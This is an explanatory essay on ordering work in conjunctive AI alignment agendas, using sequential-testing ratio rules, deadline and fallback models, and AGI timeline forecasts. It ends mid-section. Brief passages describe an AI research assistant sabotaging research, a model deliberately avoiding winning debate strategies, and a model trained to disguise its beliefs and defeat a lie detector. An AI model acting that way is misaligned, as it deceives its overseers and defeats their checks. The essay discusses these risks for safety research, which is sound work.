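# How short timelines change the case for working on the hardest alignment subproblem first

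## What is the case for starting with the hardest part?

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. A misaligned system pursues other goals, and researchers worry most about a capable system that undermines human oversight or gathers power for itself. No technique yet reliably rules this out for systems that outperform people in every domain. Researchers instead have agendas, which are research plans that, if they work out, lead to a way of aligning AI systems. Each agenda consists of subproblems that researchers have to solve.

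Some agendas pay off bit by bit. Others are conjunctive, which means that they deliver their full payoff only if every part works out. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe a plan of the conjunctive sort. They work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and their plan concerns an AI research assistant that might sabotage the research it does for its developer. Two AI systems debate the answer to a question, a human judges the debate, and training rewards them accordingly. The argument that the assistant is safe then rests on four claims:

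- Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
- A system that plays this well makes mistakes, dishonest answers included, in only a small fraction of cases.
- The error rate stays low after deployment, because training continues.
- The setting in which the system works can tolerate the errors that remain.

The argument fails if any one of its claims fails, and some claims are less secure than others. To defend the claim about best play, a developer needs evidence that the model is not deliberately avoiding winning strategies to keep training from reinforcing them. Buhl and colleagues write that they do not currently know how to get this evidence.

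A team with an agenda like this has to decide where to begin, and a common rule is to start with the hardest part, meaning the part most likely to prove impossible. This may not be the part that takes the most work, since a routine part can take years and still be almost sure to succeed. The rule has become contentious because of short timelines (forecasts that AI will soon be so powerful that alignment methods must already be in use). But its basic logic doesn't depend on AI, and is easiest to see when time is plentiful.

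### A two-part example

Suppose a team wants to certify that an AI model is honest. The team needs a method that reveals what a model believes even when the model hides it (part R), and software that runs this method on the largest and most capable models (part B). Each part takes six months, so they differ only in risk. R has a 60% chance of proving impossible, while B is sure to succeed. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

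The doubt about R is realistic, though, because researchers have a partial version of it and know where it fails. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a forensic technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger response to the true one. Dingeto gives a language model a question with several candidate answers and records its internal activations at the end of each candidate. On questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, he averages the difference between the activations for the right and wrong answers. This average defines a direction. On a new question, he takes the candidate whose activations lie furthest along that direction to be the one the model recognises as correct.

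Dingeto tried this on eight open models that were instructed to give wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly. The method identified the concealed answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87. Chance is 0.25, and questions the models really could not answer gave 0.28 to 0.40. This is a good result for auditing a model that has not learned to fool this kind of test. Certification needs more, because a model that conceals information may also have learned to conceal it from the readout. Dingeto says that a model trained to disguise its recognition can defeat the method.

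The team would also have trouble telling whether it had solved R. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that nobody can test such a detector without examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the field lacks them. They judged several workarounds valuable but probably not enough on their own. So the team could finish its six months with a detector that seems to work but no way to show that it does, which counts as a failure for the purpose of certification.

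### The argument from wasted work

Alignment researchers who defend the rule argue roughly that if R is impossible, the agenda fails, and everything the team did for it before finding this out is wasted. Working on B doesn't reveal the problem, because the team can build the software on schedule and without bugs even if the plan it serves could never have worked. The larger the routine part, the more work the team loses.

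They also observe that researchers tend to avoid a problem they may not be able to solve and turn to one they know how to work on. This tendency is strongest when the routine part is fun or gives quick feedback, because each small success then feels like progress on the whole agenda. Outside alignment, Astro Teller, the head of Alphabet's laboratory X, also tells teams to start with the hardest part, which he compares to training a monkey before building its pedestal.

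The defenders accept that easy work may come first when it helps with the hard part or shows how tractable the hard part is. They object to working on the easy part as a way of avoiding the hard one. In the example, the team might need a small piece of B, enough to record activations from one mid-sized model, before it can test any idea for R. For the same reason, a problem on a longer list can deserve an early place if solving it would clarify many others.

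The two can look identical from outside for months, and a team can fool itself as well. It helps to ask which result of the easy work would change the team's estimate for R. Recording activations from one model could change it, since the signal might turn out to be missing, but a polished interface for auditors could not, however useful it might be later.

### From the argument to an exact rule

In the example, starting with B instead of R adds an expected 3.6 months of work. If the team starts with R, it spends six months on R and, in the 40% of cases where R succeeds, another six months on B. The expected total is 6 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4 months. If the team starts with B, the total is always 12 months, because B is certain to succeed and the team then spends six months on R.

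The 3.6-month difference comes entirely from the cases in which R fails, because the team that began with R then never builds the software. In either order, the agenda has a 40% chance of success and takes 12 months if it succeeds.

Now let both tasks have some chance of failing. Call their costs c₁ and c₂, in months of work, and the probabilities that they prove impossible q₁ and q₂. Assume that the outcome of one task tells the team nothing about the other, and that the team stops at the first failure. The expected work is then

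- c₁ + (1 − q₁)c₂ if task 1 comes first,
- c₂ + (1 − q₂)c₁ if task 2 comes first.

Cancelling the terms that the two lines share shows that task 1 should come first when q₁c₂ is larger than q₂c₁. Dividing both sides by c₁c₂ turns this condition into q₁/c₁ > q₂/c₂, so the team should start with the task that has the higher probability of failure per month of work.

The same swap argument gives the best order for a longer list. Swapping two neighbouring tasks doesn't affect the expected work on the tasks before them. It doesn't affect the tasks after them either, because the team reaches those only if both neighbours succeed, and the chance of that is the same in either order. So the swap helps or hurts just as it would if the two tasks stood alone. Any list that isn't sorted by q/c, highest first, has at least one neighbouring pair out of order. Swapping such pairs until none remain sorts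 the list without ever increasing the expected work.

The ratio is 0.6/6, or 0.1 per month, for R and zero for B. R therefore comes first, as it would with any nonzero chance of failure, because B carries no risk.

However, a quick check with a modest chance of ruling out the plan is sometimes worth making before a long attempt with a large chance of doing so. Suppose that B took only two weeks and had a 10% chance of failing. R would still be six times as likely to fail, but B's ratio of failure probability to time would be 0.1/0.5, or 0.2 per month, twice that of R. Starting with B would take 0.5 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.9 months on average, and starting with R would take 6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 6.2 months.

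### When does failure become visible?

The calculation so far assumes that the team learns whether a task is possible only when it finishes it. Teams often find out sooner, and this sometimes reverses which task they should do first. In an example from advice to machine-learning researchers, a project needs two tasks to succeed. The easy one takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time. The hard one takes 4 hours and succeeds 40% of the time.

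If a task's failure shows only at the end, the easy task should come first. It fails 10% of the time, which saves the 240 minutes the hard task would take, or 24 minutes on average. Starting with the hard task saves 30 minutes 60% of the time, or 18 minutes on average. The difference is small enough that the hard task should come first if it took 2 hours instead of 4, or if the easy one succeeded 95% of the time instead of 90%.

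Now suppose that failure can become apparent at any moment, and that the chance of this happening in the next minute, if it hasn't happened yet, stays constant. This is a Poisson process. A task with success probability p and full length T then has a failure rate of −ln(p)/T. The rate is 0.211 per hour for the easy task and 0.229 for the hard task, so the hard task should come first, but only by a small margin.

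| Expected total time | Easy task first | Hard task first |
|---|---|---|
| Failure shows only at the end | 246 minutes | 252 minutes |
| Failure shows at a constant rate | 169.9 minutes | 168.5 minutes |

Both calculations apply the same rule. When failure can show early, a task that fails usually stops before its full length, so its expected duration is less than T. Dividing the probability of failure by this expected duration gives the constant rate. The hard task moves to the front because most attempts at it fail, and failing attempts now end sooner.

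The table also shows that the order matters little when the ratios are close, with a difference of six minutes in one row and less than two in the other. In the R and B example, the ratios are far apart. If R's failure came at a constant rate, the team would spend an average of 3.9 months on R instead of six. Starting with R would then take 6.3 months in expectation, and starting with B would take 9.9. The gap is still 3.6 months because in either model it equals the 60% chance of failure times the six months of software.

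"Hardest first" therefore more precisely means doing first whatever is most informative per unit of time. Difficulty in the everyday sense combines the chance of failure, which is a reason to do a task earlier, with the amount of labour, which is a reason to do it later. If all tasks are equally risky, the quickest should come first. A team also need not rank whole parts, because a two-week experiment that could show that R fails has its own ratio of risk to time, usually a much better one than R as a whole.

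### What operations research adds

The rule is much older than alignment research and comes from quality engineering, where an inspector runs a series of tests on a product and rejects it at the first failure. Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar (2004) describe this setting as a special case of a classic scheduling problem, in which jobs of different lengths and urgency wait for one machine. Mathematicians call the general subject sequential testing, and they use the term "series system" for a system that works only if all its components work. A conjunctive agenda is a series system whose components are research problems.

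*Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025), a review of two decades of this work, states the ratio rule for series systems and credits the proof to a 1972 paper by Butterworth. The review inverts the ratio, ranking components by cost divided by failure probability, lowest first, which gives the same order. It also covers systems that work as soon as any one component works. For these, the tester should rank components by cost divided by probability of success, again lowest first, so promising, low-cost alternatives are tested before long shots.

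Real agendas mix the two structures. An agenda might need both R and B, while any one of several methods would be enough to solve R. Coolen, Wei and colleagues studied such research projects in *Project scheduling with modular project completion on a bottleneck resource*. Every module of the project has to succeed, but a module succeeds as soon as one of its activities does. For projects in which each module has a single activity and no activity has to wait for another, they state the ratio rule as a theorem, with the condition that it is better not to start the project if the expected profit is negative even in the best order.

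The condition also matters in the R and B example. Suppose we measure the value of a finished certification method in months of the team's work. The agenda succeeds 40% of the time, so with R first it is worth starting if that value exceeds 8.4/0.4, or 21 months. With B first, the threshold is 12/0.4, or 30 months. A team that values success at 25 months should therefore take on the agenda only if it starts with R.

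When modules contain alternative routes, a fixed order can do worse than a plan that adapts to results. In one instance from Coolen and colleagues, two modules each have a cheap route at cost 1 and an expensive route at cost 3, every route has a 50% chance of working, and success is worth 13. The best plan starts with the cheap route in one module. If that fails, the team tries the cheap route in the other module before any expensive one, and it gives up if both cheap routes fail. This plan earns 3.00 on average, against 2.94 for the best fixed order. The gap is larger in another of their instances, where the best adaptive plan earns 1.18 and no fixed order earns anything. A team with several routes to the hardest part of its agenda can use the ratio rule to choose its next step, but it has to choose again after every result.

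De Reyck and Leus (2008), in *R&D project scheduling when activities may fail*, observe that the project-planning literature had typically ignored technological failure and scheduled only for the scenario in which the project succeeds. Their model ends the project if any activity fails, and it maximises net present value, which counts later money for less than earlier money. They proved the problem NP-hard, so computer scientists expect no method to solve every large instance quickly. An earlier version of the work, *Managing technology risk in R&D project planning*, uses drug development as its motivating case, because a medicine must pass a series of stages and most candidates fail at one of them.

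The difficulty comes from constraints on the order of work in real projects. When stages follow one another and the planner can arrange them freely, the best sequence is easy to find, even with discounting. *Moments and distribution of the net present value of a serial project* (Creemers, 2018) showed this and proved that finding the sequence is equivalent to the old problem of detecting a fault at the least cost. When some tasks have to wait for others, the easy solution works only for certain patterns of dependency, and Ünlüyurt reports that the general case is NP-complete. This is the formal counterpart of the defenders' exception. If R can't be tested without a piece of B, the team has to weigh that piece and R together, and it can be worth doing the piece early even though it carries no risk of its own.

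Two more of the review's complications apply strongly to alignment. The simple rule assumes that outcomes are independent, and without independence the problem is again NP-complete, even for a series system. Parts of an alignment agenda are rarely independent. If models learn to disguise their beliefs, for example, that defeats R and probably also damages every other part that relies on reading activations. The rule also assumes that a test gives the right answer, but a failed attempt at R is only weak evidence that R is impossible, because the method or the team may have been bad. The 60% in the example assumes a clear result, which real projects seldom produce.

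Nobody knows the chance that R is impossible to within ten percentage points, and a careful forecaster might offer only a range. Tan and Nagarajan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing*, study tests whose probabilities are given as intervals, where the planner wants the order that minimizes expected work in the worst case. This is hard for systems that need, say, three successes out of five, but simple for a series system. There, expected work grows whenever any task becomes more likely to succeed, because the team carries on for longer. In the worst case, then, every task has its highest probability of success, and the planner applies the ratio rule to those probabilities. In the R and B example, R still comes first if its chance of failure is anywhere between 30% and 80%, and the expected saving is between 1.8 and 4.8 months.

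### Is the hard part worth attacking at all?

The main objection to the rule does not dispute the arithmetic. Its proponents say that a team facing two tractable subproblems and one frightening mess should not charge at the mess. It should look again at what it is trying to achieve, and ask:

1. Is there any reason to think that the whole problem is solvable, even in principle?
2. Can the team get most of the value without the hardest part?
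3. Is it cheap to check whether the approaches to the easier parts will work in practice?

On this view, working directly on the hardest part makes sense only if the answers are yes, no and no, and the critics think this combination hardly ever occurs.

Their illustration is a company that matches parents with daycare places through an app. It needs to vet providers and use marketing to balance supply and demand, and it wants a booking calendar that is always correct and available. The CAP theorem rules out that calendar. When a distributed computer system's network splits into parts that cannot reach each other, the system has to give up either consistent data or guaranteed availability. A founder who tried to beat the theorem first would never open for business, so sensible engineers accept a calendar that is occasionally out of date.

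The critics' example supports the rule more than they intend. Reading up on the theorem takes an afternoon and shows that the calendar, as specified, is impossible. A founder who looks at the calendar first learns to relax the specification before building anything on top of it. Looking at the hardest part first doesn't have to mean spending years on it, and an argument that settles whether the whole problem is solvable is a very quick test. A check on an easier part also goes first if it is quick and could come out badly, because its ratio is then high, as with the two-week version of B above. Both cases fit the rule if "hardest" means most informative per month.

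A serious objection to starting with the hardest part is that most of the value might be available some other way. If so, the agenda is not conjunctive, because it can be valuable even if some parts remain unsolved. Defenders of the rule reply that a childcare company can earn a bit more money for each problem it partly solves, but alignment does not work like that. Someone who understands everything about a model except whether it is deceiving its developers may be no safer than someone who understands nothing about it. Critics answer that nobody has established that alignment is all-or-nothing. Solutions to the easier parts might compensate for flaws in a solution to the hardest one, or combine with a substitute that no one has thought of yet.

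The debate plan partly supports both sides. Its argument needs all four of its claims to be true, as the defenders would expect. But Buhl and colleagues also think that several independent arguments, each with flaws, might add up to a decent case for safety, and they designed the plan for a setting that tolerates a few errors. An agenda can need every part to work and still be only one of several supports for the same conclusion. The value of a finished part then depends on the other supports, so neither side can determine it by looking at one agenda.

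Even so, partial value weakens the rule less than it seems to. Suppose the software B would be worth something to auditors without R, and let v be that value, measured in months of the team's work. If v is below six, the team should build B only if R succeeds, and starting with R is still better by 0.6 × (6 − v) months. If v is above six, B is worth building whether or not R succeeds, so the order makes no difference. Starting with B is never better, because a team that starts with R and fails can still build B afterwards.

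That "afterwards" rests on the ratio rule's unstated assumption that there is no deadline. The rule minimises expected work, and a month of work counts equally whenever it falls. Discounting, as in the model of De Reyck and Leus, makes a late payoff worth somewhat less than an early one, but it sets no date after which the payoff is worth nothing. Ünlüyurt mentions an NP-hard variant in which testing has to stop after a fixed number of tests. Under the ratio rule, the 8.4 and 12 months in the example are the same whether powerful AI is one year away or fifty.

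## How does a deadline change the value of learning early that an agenda will fail?

Forecasts from 2026 cover nearly the whole of that range. For a team with an alignment agenda, the deadline is the date after which a result is too late to use. It falls before the AI that the result is meant for arrives, because developers need time to implement a method. To estimate its deadline, a team also has to know what kind of AI a forecast is about, and the best-known forecasts are about quite different things.

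### How soon could the deadline be?

Paul Christiano gives some of the shortest estimates. He heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models on people's judgements. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. By superintelligence he meant systems much better than humans at almost everything, which humans would have very little chance of controlling.

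Christiano also forecasts AI takeover, and in the same interview he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports a lecture in which he called the risk over the next three years high. By takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and that a person could no more stop them than stop the US military. Takeover requires both that such AI arrives and that people lose control of it, so anyone who gives takeover a 10% chance must think arrival at least that likely. The risk also depends on what developers do. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his view as a 50% chance of disaster if the companies press ahead as fast as they can.

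Demis Hassabis, who founded the company that became Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in two to three years. Earlier in 2026, his estimate was three to five years, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'It's Soon'*. By AGI, Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he proposes is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity.

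Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg has forecast an easier milestone, "minimal AGI", which he defines as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Legg gave this a 50% chance by 2028, with full AGI three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. That would put full AGI in the early 2030s, somewhat later than Hassabis expects something similar.

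The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a much later date. It surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100. Assuming it will, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. An expert who held all the median views would therefore give AGI only a 20% chance by 2039, and would reach even odds some years after 2050.

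The panel's event is also more demanding than it sounds. The system has to be commercially available, outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the useful tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. More than half of the panel has to agree that it exists. A developer could still need an alignment method for an AI that would not count, such as one that had not been released or one that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at accountancy.

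Even people who forecast similar events disagree by a decade or more about when they will happen. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil attributed the difference mainly to whether AI systems could keep speeding up AI research for a long time with fixed computing power and roughly fixed data. He gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%.

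Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute survey asked its panel to predict the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median answers were about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This is a reason to discount the panel's 2050 forecast, though a forecaster can underestimate progress over the next 18 months and still be right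 about the next 25 years.

The deadline for the team that wants to certify honest models is when a developer starts to rely on models that it cannot check in any other way. If those models do AI research, the team has about a year by Kokotajlo's forecast and more than a decade by Erdil's. No team knows its deadline, and that uncertainty has its own effects, but the value of learning early that an agenda will fail is easiest to see if we assume a fixed date.

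### Nothing to do with the saved time

Suppose there is only one team, and it knows that its deadline is T months away. As before, part R (the method for revealing what a model believes) takes six months and has a 60% chance of proving impossible, and part B (the software) takes six months and is sure to succeed. Suppose also that finishing only one part is worth nothing, and that the team has no fallback, so it would have nothing useful to do if the agenda failed.

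The order then makes no difference. If T is 12 months or more, the team has a 40% chance of success whichever part it does first, because success requires both parts and there is time for both. If T is less than 12 months, the team fails in either order. Starting with R still saves an expected 3.6 months of work, as the ratio rule implies, but the team can't use the saved time.

The ratio rule counts every month of work as a loss, which makes sense only if the team could spend that month on something else. With a deadline, a month saved by learning early that a plan will fail is worth whatever the team can do with it before the deadline. If the team can do nothing with it, learning early that R is impossible only leaves them idle for longer.

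### What a fallback adds

Suppose the team also has a fallback, such as a simpler method for limiting the damage a dishonest model can do. Let F(t) be the fallback's value when the team has t months left to work on it, as a fraction of the value of completing the agenda. Let r and b be the lengths of the two parts and q the chance that R fails. The model is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from the literature.

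If R succeeds, the team finishes both parts at the same time in either order, so these cases cancel. If R fails, a team that started with R finds out after r months and has T − r months left. A team that started with B finds out after r + b months and has T − r − b left. Starting with R therefore gains

q × [F(T − r) − F(T − r − b)].

The bracket is the extra value that the fallback gets from the b months that the team would otherwise have spent on the routine part. The gain is large when those months matter a lot to the fallback and zero when they don't. (The formula assumes that T is at least r + b. With less time than that, the agenda can't succeed, and the team should go straight to the fallback.)

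How much the months matter depends on how the fallback's value changes with the time available for it. Suppose first that the fallback has a minimum useful time of 12 months, so it is worth 0.3 if the team has at least that long for it and nothing otherwise.

- With a deadline of 36 months, a team that starts with R has 30 months left when R fails, and a team that starts with B has 24. Both can complete the fallback, so the gain is zero.
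- With 20 months, the team that starts with R has 14 months left and can complete the fallback. The team that starts with B has eight and can't. The gain is 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18.
- With 14 months, the teams have eight months and two months left. Neither is enough, and the gain is zero again.

Suppose instead that the fallback has no minimum and its value grows quickly at first and then more slowly, according to F(t) = 0.3(1 − e^(−t/12)). Six months of work are then worth 0.12, a year is worth 0.19, and the value never exceeds 0.3. The gain from starting with R is now about 0.01 with a deadline of 36 months, 0.04 with 20 months and 0.06 with 14 months.

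| Deadline | Gain if the fallback needs 12 months | Gain if the fallback builds up smoothly |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 0 | 0.01 |
| 20 months | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 14 months | 0 | 0.06 |

In the smooth case, the rule becomes more valuable as the deadline gets closer, because the first months on a fallback are worth more than later ones. When the team has plenty of time, losing six months removes only the last and least productive months of a long effort. The same loss with a 14-month deadline reduces the time for the fallback from eight months to two.

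With a minimum useful time, the rule matters only for deadlines between 18 months, which is just enough for R and the fallback, and 24 months, which is enough for R, B and the fallback in any order. The width of this band is always b, the length of the routine part. An agenda with two years of routine work would have a two-year band, so teams with a lot of routine work should care most about this question.

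Most real fallbacks probably combine the two cases. A team needs a few months before it can contribute anything, and then it makes progress at a decreasing rate. If the smooth fallback produces nothing for the first four months, the gain is about 0.01 with a 36-month deadline, 0.07 with 16 months, and 0.03 with 12. Shorter deadlines therefore strengthen the case for starting with the hardest part until they leave too little time for the fallback to produce anything, and after that they remove the reason for it.

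Within this model, starting with R is never a mistake, even when the deadline is short. More time can't make the fallback worse, so the gain from learning early is never negative. At 14 months in the first case, the team loses nothing by starting with R. Starting with B can be better only if B is worth something by itself.

A fallback also affects whether the team should take on the agenda at all. Suppose R has a 90% chance of failing, the deadline is 20 months away and the fallback needs 12 months. Going straight to the fallback is worth 0.3. Trying the agenda with R first is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.37, because the team can still turn to the fallback if R fails. Trying it with B first is worth only 0.1. The agenda is therefore worth trying, but only if the team starts with R. If the deadline is 14 months away, the agenda is worth 0.1 in either order, so the team should drop it and begin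 the fallback immediately.

### Do timelines matter only when they are very short?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2022) that timelines hardly matter for the choice of alignment research. He estimated that, at any given time, it would take about 18 months to implement the best current idea, do some basic tests and deploy it. If powerful AI is further away than that, he argued, researchers should improve their understanding and look for better ideas, and it makes little difference whether they have 10 years or 100. He put the equivalent cutoff for training new researchers at about five years.

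The model's results match his view about distant deadlines. With the smooth fallback, starting with R gains about 0.00001 when the deadline is 10 years away, and even less at 100 years. These gains are too small to guide the choice between R and B.

But the model gives this result because the tasks in the example are short. If each took six times as long, so that R and B needed three years each and the fallback needed six, the order would matter for deadlines between 9 and 12 years. A team that expected powerful AI in 10 years would then have a strong reason to start with R, and a team that expected it in 30 would have none. Wentworth accepts the general point. When a commenter called sudo asked what would follow if deployment took five years, Wentworth replied that he would then care a little about the difference between 10 years and 100, but still mostly not about the difference between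 30 and 100.

So the disagreement is largely about how long the relevant work takes. Wentworth defends his figure as an upper bound for a complicated software project. He thinks the true figure is probably below six months, and that a competent team takes longer than 18 months only if it has run into unsolved research problems. This bound is reasonable for B, but it doesn't apply to R, which is an unsolved research problem that someone must solve before a conjunctive agenda can deliver its payoff.

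The forecasts have also moved since 2022. Wentworth wrote that year that most people who estimated timelines were very confident that AI would not take off within 18 months. Christiano, who gives superintelligence a one in three chance of arriving within a year, is far less confident that takeoff is that far off. A team that takes his estimate seriously should care about timelines even by Wentworth's own test.

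Sudo's first objection was that a team with little time should try to shorten the 18 months that deployment takes. Paying engineers to build the best current idea into commercial models might be a waste if powerful AI is decades away, but very important if it is close. The model supports this, because time spent on deployment reduces the time left for research. If powerful AI is 24 months away and deployment takes 18, the research deadline is only six months off, and the team can finish neither the agenda nor the fallback. If engineers cut deployment to six months, the research deadline moves to 18 months. The team then has time for the agenda, and if it starts with R and R fails, it has exactly the 12 months it needs for the fallback. Faster deployment can therefore make it useful to learn early that R fails.

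Sudo also objected that some ideas are worth developing only if there is enough time. For instance, defining precisely what makes something an agent with goals might help a lot, but is unlikely to yield much without a long period of work. Better ways of confining an AI might gain only a few weeks, but would do so sooner. If this is right, which ideas are better depends on the deadline, so "look for better ideas" can't mean the same thing for every deadline beyond 18 months.

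Wentworth disagreed, and called this a crux. He expects the most important foundational progress to come from convergent subproblems, which block many approaches. Solving one opens new strategies, so he thinks foundational work usually produces useful results before it is finished. His own work on abstraction began with questions about the nature of agents, and he thinks it may be relevant to tools for reading a model's internal concepts.

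This answer works for some foundational problems, but it doesn't address when the benefits will arrive, which a team with a deadline needs to know. "Potentially relevant" tools still have to be built. A result that makes a new strategy possible 10 months before the deadline is of little use if the strategy takes a year to carry out.

A reply published soon afterwards, *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)*, mostly accepts Wentworth's premises but rejects his conclusion. It estimates that AGI is about 10 years away, give or take five, with a small chance of a much earlier breakthrough. With perhaps only five years left, mentoring becomes less valuable, and so does research that needs many serial hours, where each step has to wait for the one before. The point about serial work fits the model well. A team can shorten B by hiring more people if the software can be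 divided among them, but if R is a chain of experiments in which each result determines the next, extra staff won't shorten it much.

Other commenters pointed out that timelines also help predict what kind of AI to prepare for. Daniel Paleka noted that methods for interpreting transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, might fail completely on another architecture. Adam Jermyn added that if AGI comes soon, it will probably resemble current systems, while a longer wait leaves time for a new kind of system. Wentworth agreed that the architecture matters a great deal but thought researchers should investigate it directly instead of inferring it from a timeline.

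This affects R, since the team would develop its method on current models. A short deadline makes it more likely that the method will still apply to the models that need certifying, which lowers q. The agenda is then more likely to succeed, and learning early that it will fail is worth a little less. If q fell from 0.6 to 0.5, for instance, the gain at 20 months in the first case would fall from 0.18 to 0.15. The change is too small to alter the order, but it shows that a team can't always change the deadline in the formula without changing other terms too.

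The commenter ryan_b doubted that anyone would switch from research to deployment just because a countdown based on an old forecast had reached 18 months. A sensible team would check whether the developments behind the forecast were on track. Similarly, a team that plans to start a fallback 12 months before the deadline needs to know which developments would indicate that the deadline is 12 months away.

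### What sets the minimum useful time?

A deadline can strengthen the rule or make it pointless, depending on how long the fallback takes to become useful, which can be anything from weeks to years. The fallback takes longest when it relies on people who still have to learn the field. Wentworth's five-year figure comes from this case. He contrasts a brilliant young person, who might need three to five years of study before making important progress, with an experienced researcher who can contribute now but has less room to improve. Another commenter, jacob_cannell, thought that if AGI is less than 10 years away, it is probably unwise to start a research career that will produce nothing for five years. If AGI is less than five years away, he suggested quickly becoming something closer to a research engineer.

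*Why AGI timeline research discourse might be overrated*, an essay from the same period, describes the choice as one between exploiting (using present skills to influence AI in the near term) and exploring (building skills for later). A team whose fallback is in an unfamiliar area has to build some new skills before it can use them, and a short deadline may leave no time to use them.

Hiring poses the same problem across the whole field. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AI fully automates its own research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, Forethought expects a shortage of talent, not money, because there is little time to start projects or to train and onboard researchers. Plans based on ready-to-use techniques therefore become more valuable. A fallback that needs 10 new specialists may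 be unusable, even if a funder is willing to pay for them.

*What's the short timeline plan?* takes this approach to planning under short timelines. It assumes no major breakthroughs in most alignment techniques and relies on roughly the tools researchers already have. Such a plan has limited potential, but a team can start on it quickly. In the model, if the team has between three and 12 months left when it learns of R's failure, a three-month fallback worth 0.15 is better than a 12-month fallback worth 0.3.

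Experienced researchers also lose something when they change subjects. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) used millions of papers and patents to measure how far scientists and inventors moved from their previous work. The impact of the new work fell steeply as that distance grew. This penalty appeared across fields, career stages, funding contexts, levels of productivity and patterns of collaboration.

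These results measure the impact of finished work, not the months it took, so they don't give a minimum useful time. People who change fields may also differ from those who stay. Still, the results suggest that when an agenda fails, the team loses more than the months it spent if the fallback is far from what it knows, because that fallback will be worth less. If moving to a distant subject halved the value of the fallback from 0.3 to 0.15, the gain at 20 months would also halve, from 0.18 to 0.09.

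This is less of a problem for a nearby fallback, and the team may be able to reuse some of its work. The effect on the order depends on what it can reuse. The team can use skills and code from R in the fallback whichever part it did first, so they shorten the minimum useful time in both orders. If they cut it from 12 months to six, the rule matters for deadlines of 12–18 months instead of 18–24. The team with a 14-month deadline now gains 0.18 by starting with R, and the team with 20 months gains nothing, because it can complete the fallback in either order.

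Code from B, by contrast, reduces what the team loses by starting with B. Suppose half of the software would also serve the fallback, perhaps because both need to record activations from large models. A team that built B first has then wasted only three months when R fails. The band shrinks to 18–21 months, and in the smooth case the gain at 20 months falls from 0.04 to 0.02. If the fallback needs all of B, the gain disappears. It also disappears if the fallback is a second attempt at R by another method, because that attempt needs B as much as the first one did, so the order doesn't affect whether the team can finish in time.

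Wentworth's later research strategy uses this kind of overlap. In the 2025 update to *The Plan*, he describes aiming at robust bottlenecks, which are problems that block a broad range of plans, and treating his stated plan as a typical example of that range rather than the only target. His main subject is natural abstraction, roughly the idea that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts because of how the world is structured. If one plan fails, progress on the bottleneck should still help the others. When a team chooses its problems this way, a failed agenda wastes less work and the next one starts sooner.

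A team can also shorten the minimum useful time in advance, especially when much of it is spent waiting for new staff or for access to a developer's models. In the first case, the team with a 14-month deadline needs only 12 months for its agenda, so it has two to spare. Suppose it spends one of them arranging what the fallback would need, and the arrangements go ahead while it works on R. The fallback would then take seven months instead of 12. If R fails, the team finds out at month seven, with exactly seven months left, so starting with R is again worth 0.18.

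## When should parts that can be deployed in time come first?

A developer can use many real parts of an agenda even if the rest never arrives. The value a finished part has on its own is its stand-alone value. The gains described so far leave it out, because they rest on the assumption that half an agenda is worth nothing. For example, the software B could run today's imperfect lie detectors on the largest models, and auditors would catch some dishonest behaviour that way even if nobody ever finds the more reliable method R. A team that starts with R risks losing this value, since the deadline may arrive before the team has built anything usable.

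### If the team knows its deadline

B's stand-alone value doesn't by itself justify building B first. If the team knows it has at least 12 months, enough for both parts, it can still build B after R fails, as it could with no deadline. Starting with R therefore can't do worse than starting with B.

The answer changes if the known deadline is six to 12 months away. The team can then finish only one part, and R is useless without software to run it, so the team should build B.

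This argument treats B as equally valuable whenever it is finished before the deadline. But a monitor for models that people already use is worth more the sooner it is running. Suppose completing the whole agenda is worth 1 and each month of use adds 0.01. Building B first would give six more months of use, worth 0.06. With a 14-month deadline, the two orders otherwise tie, so this would be a reason to start with B.

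### If the deadline is uncertain

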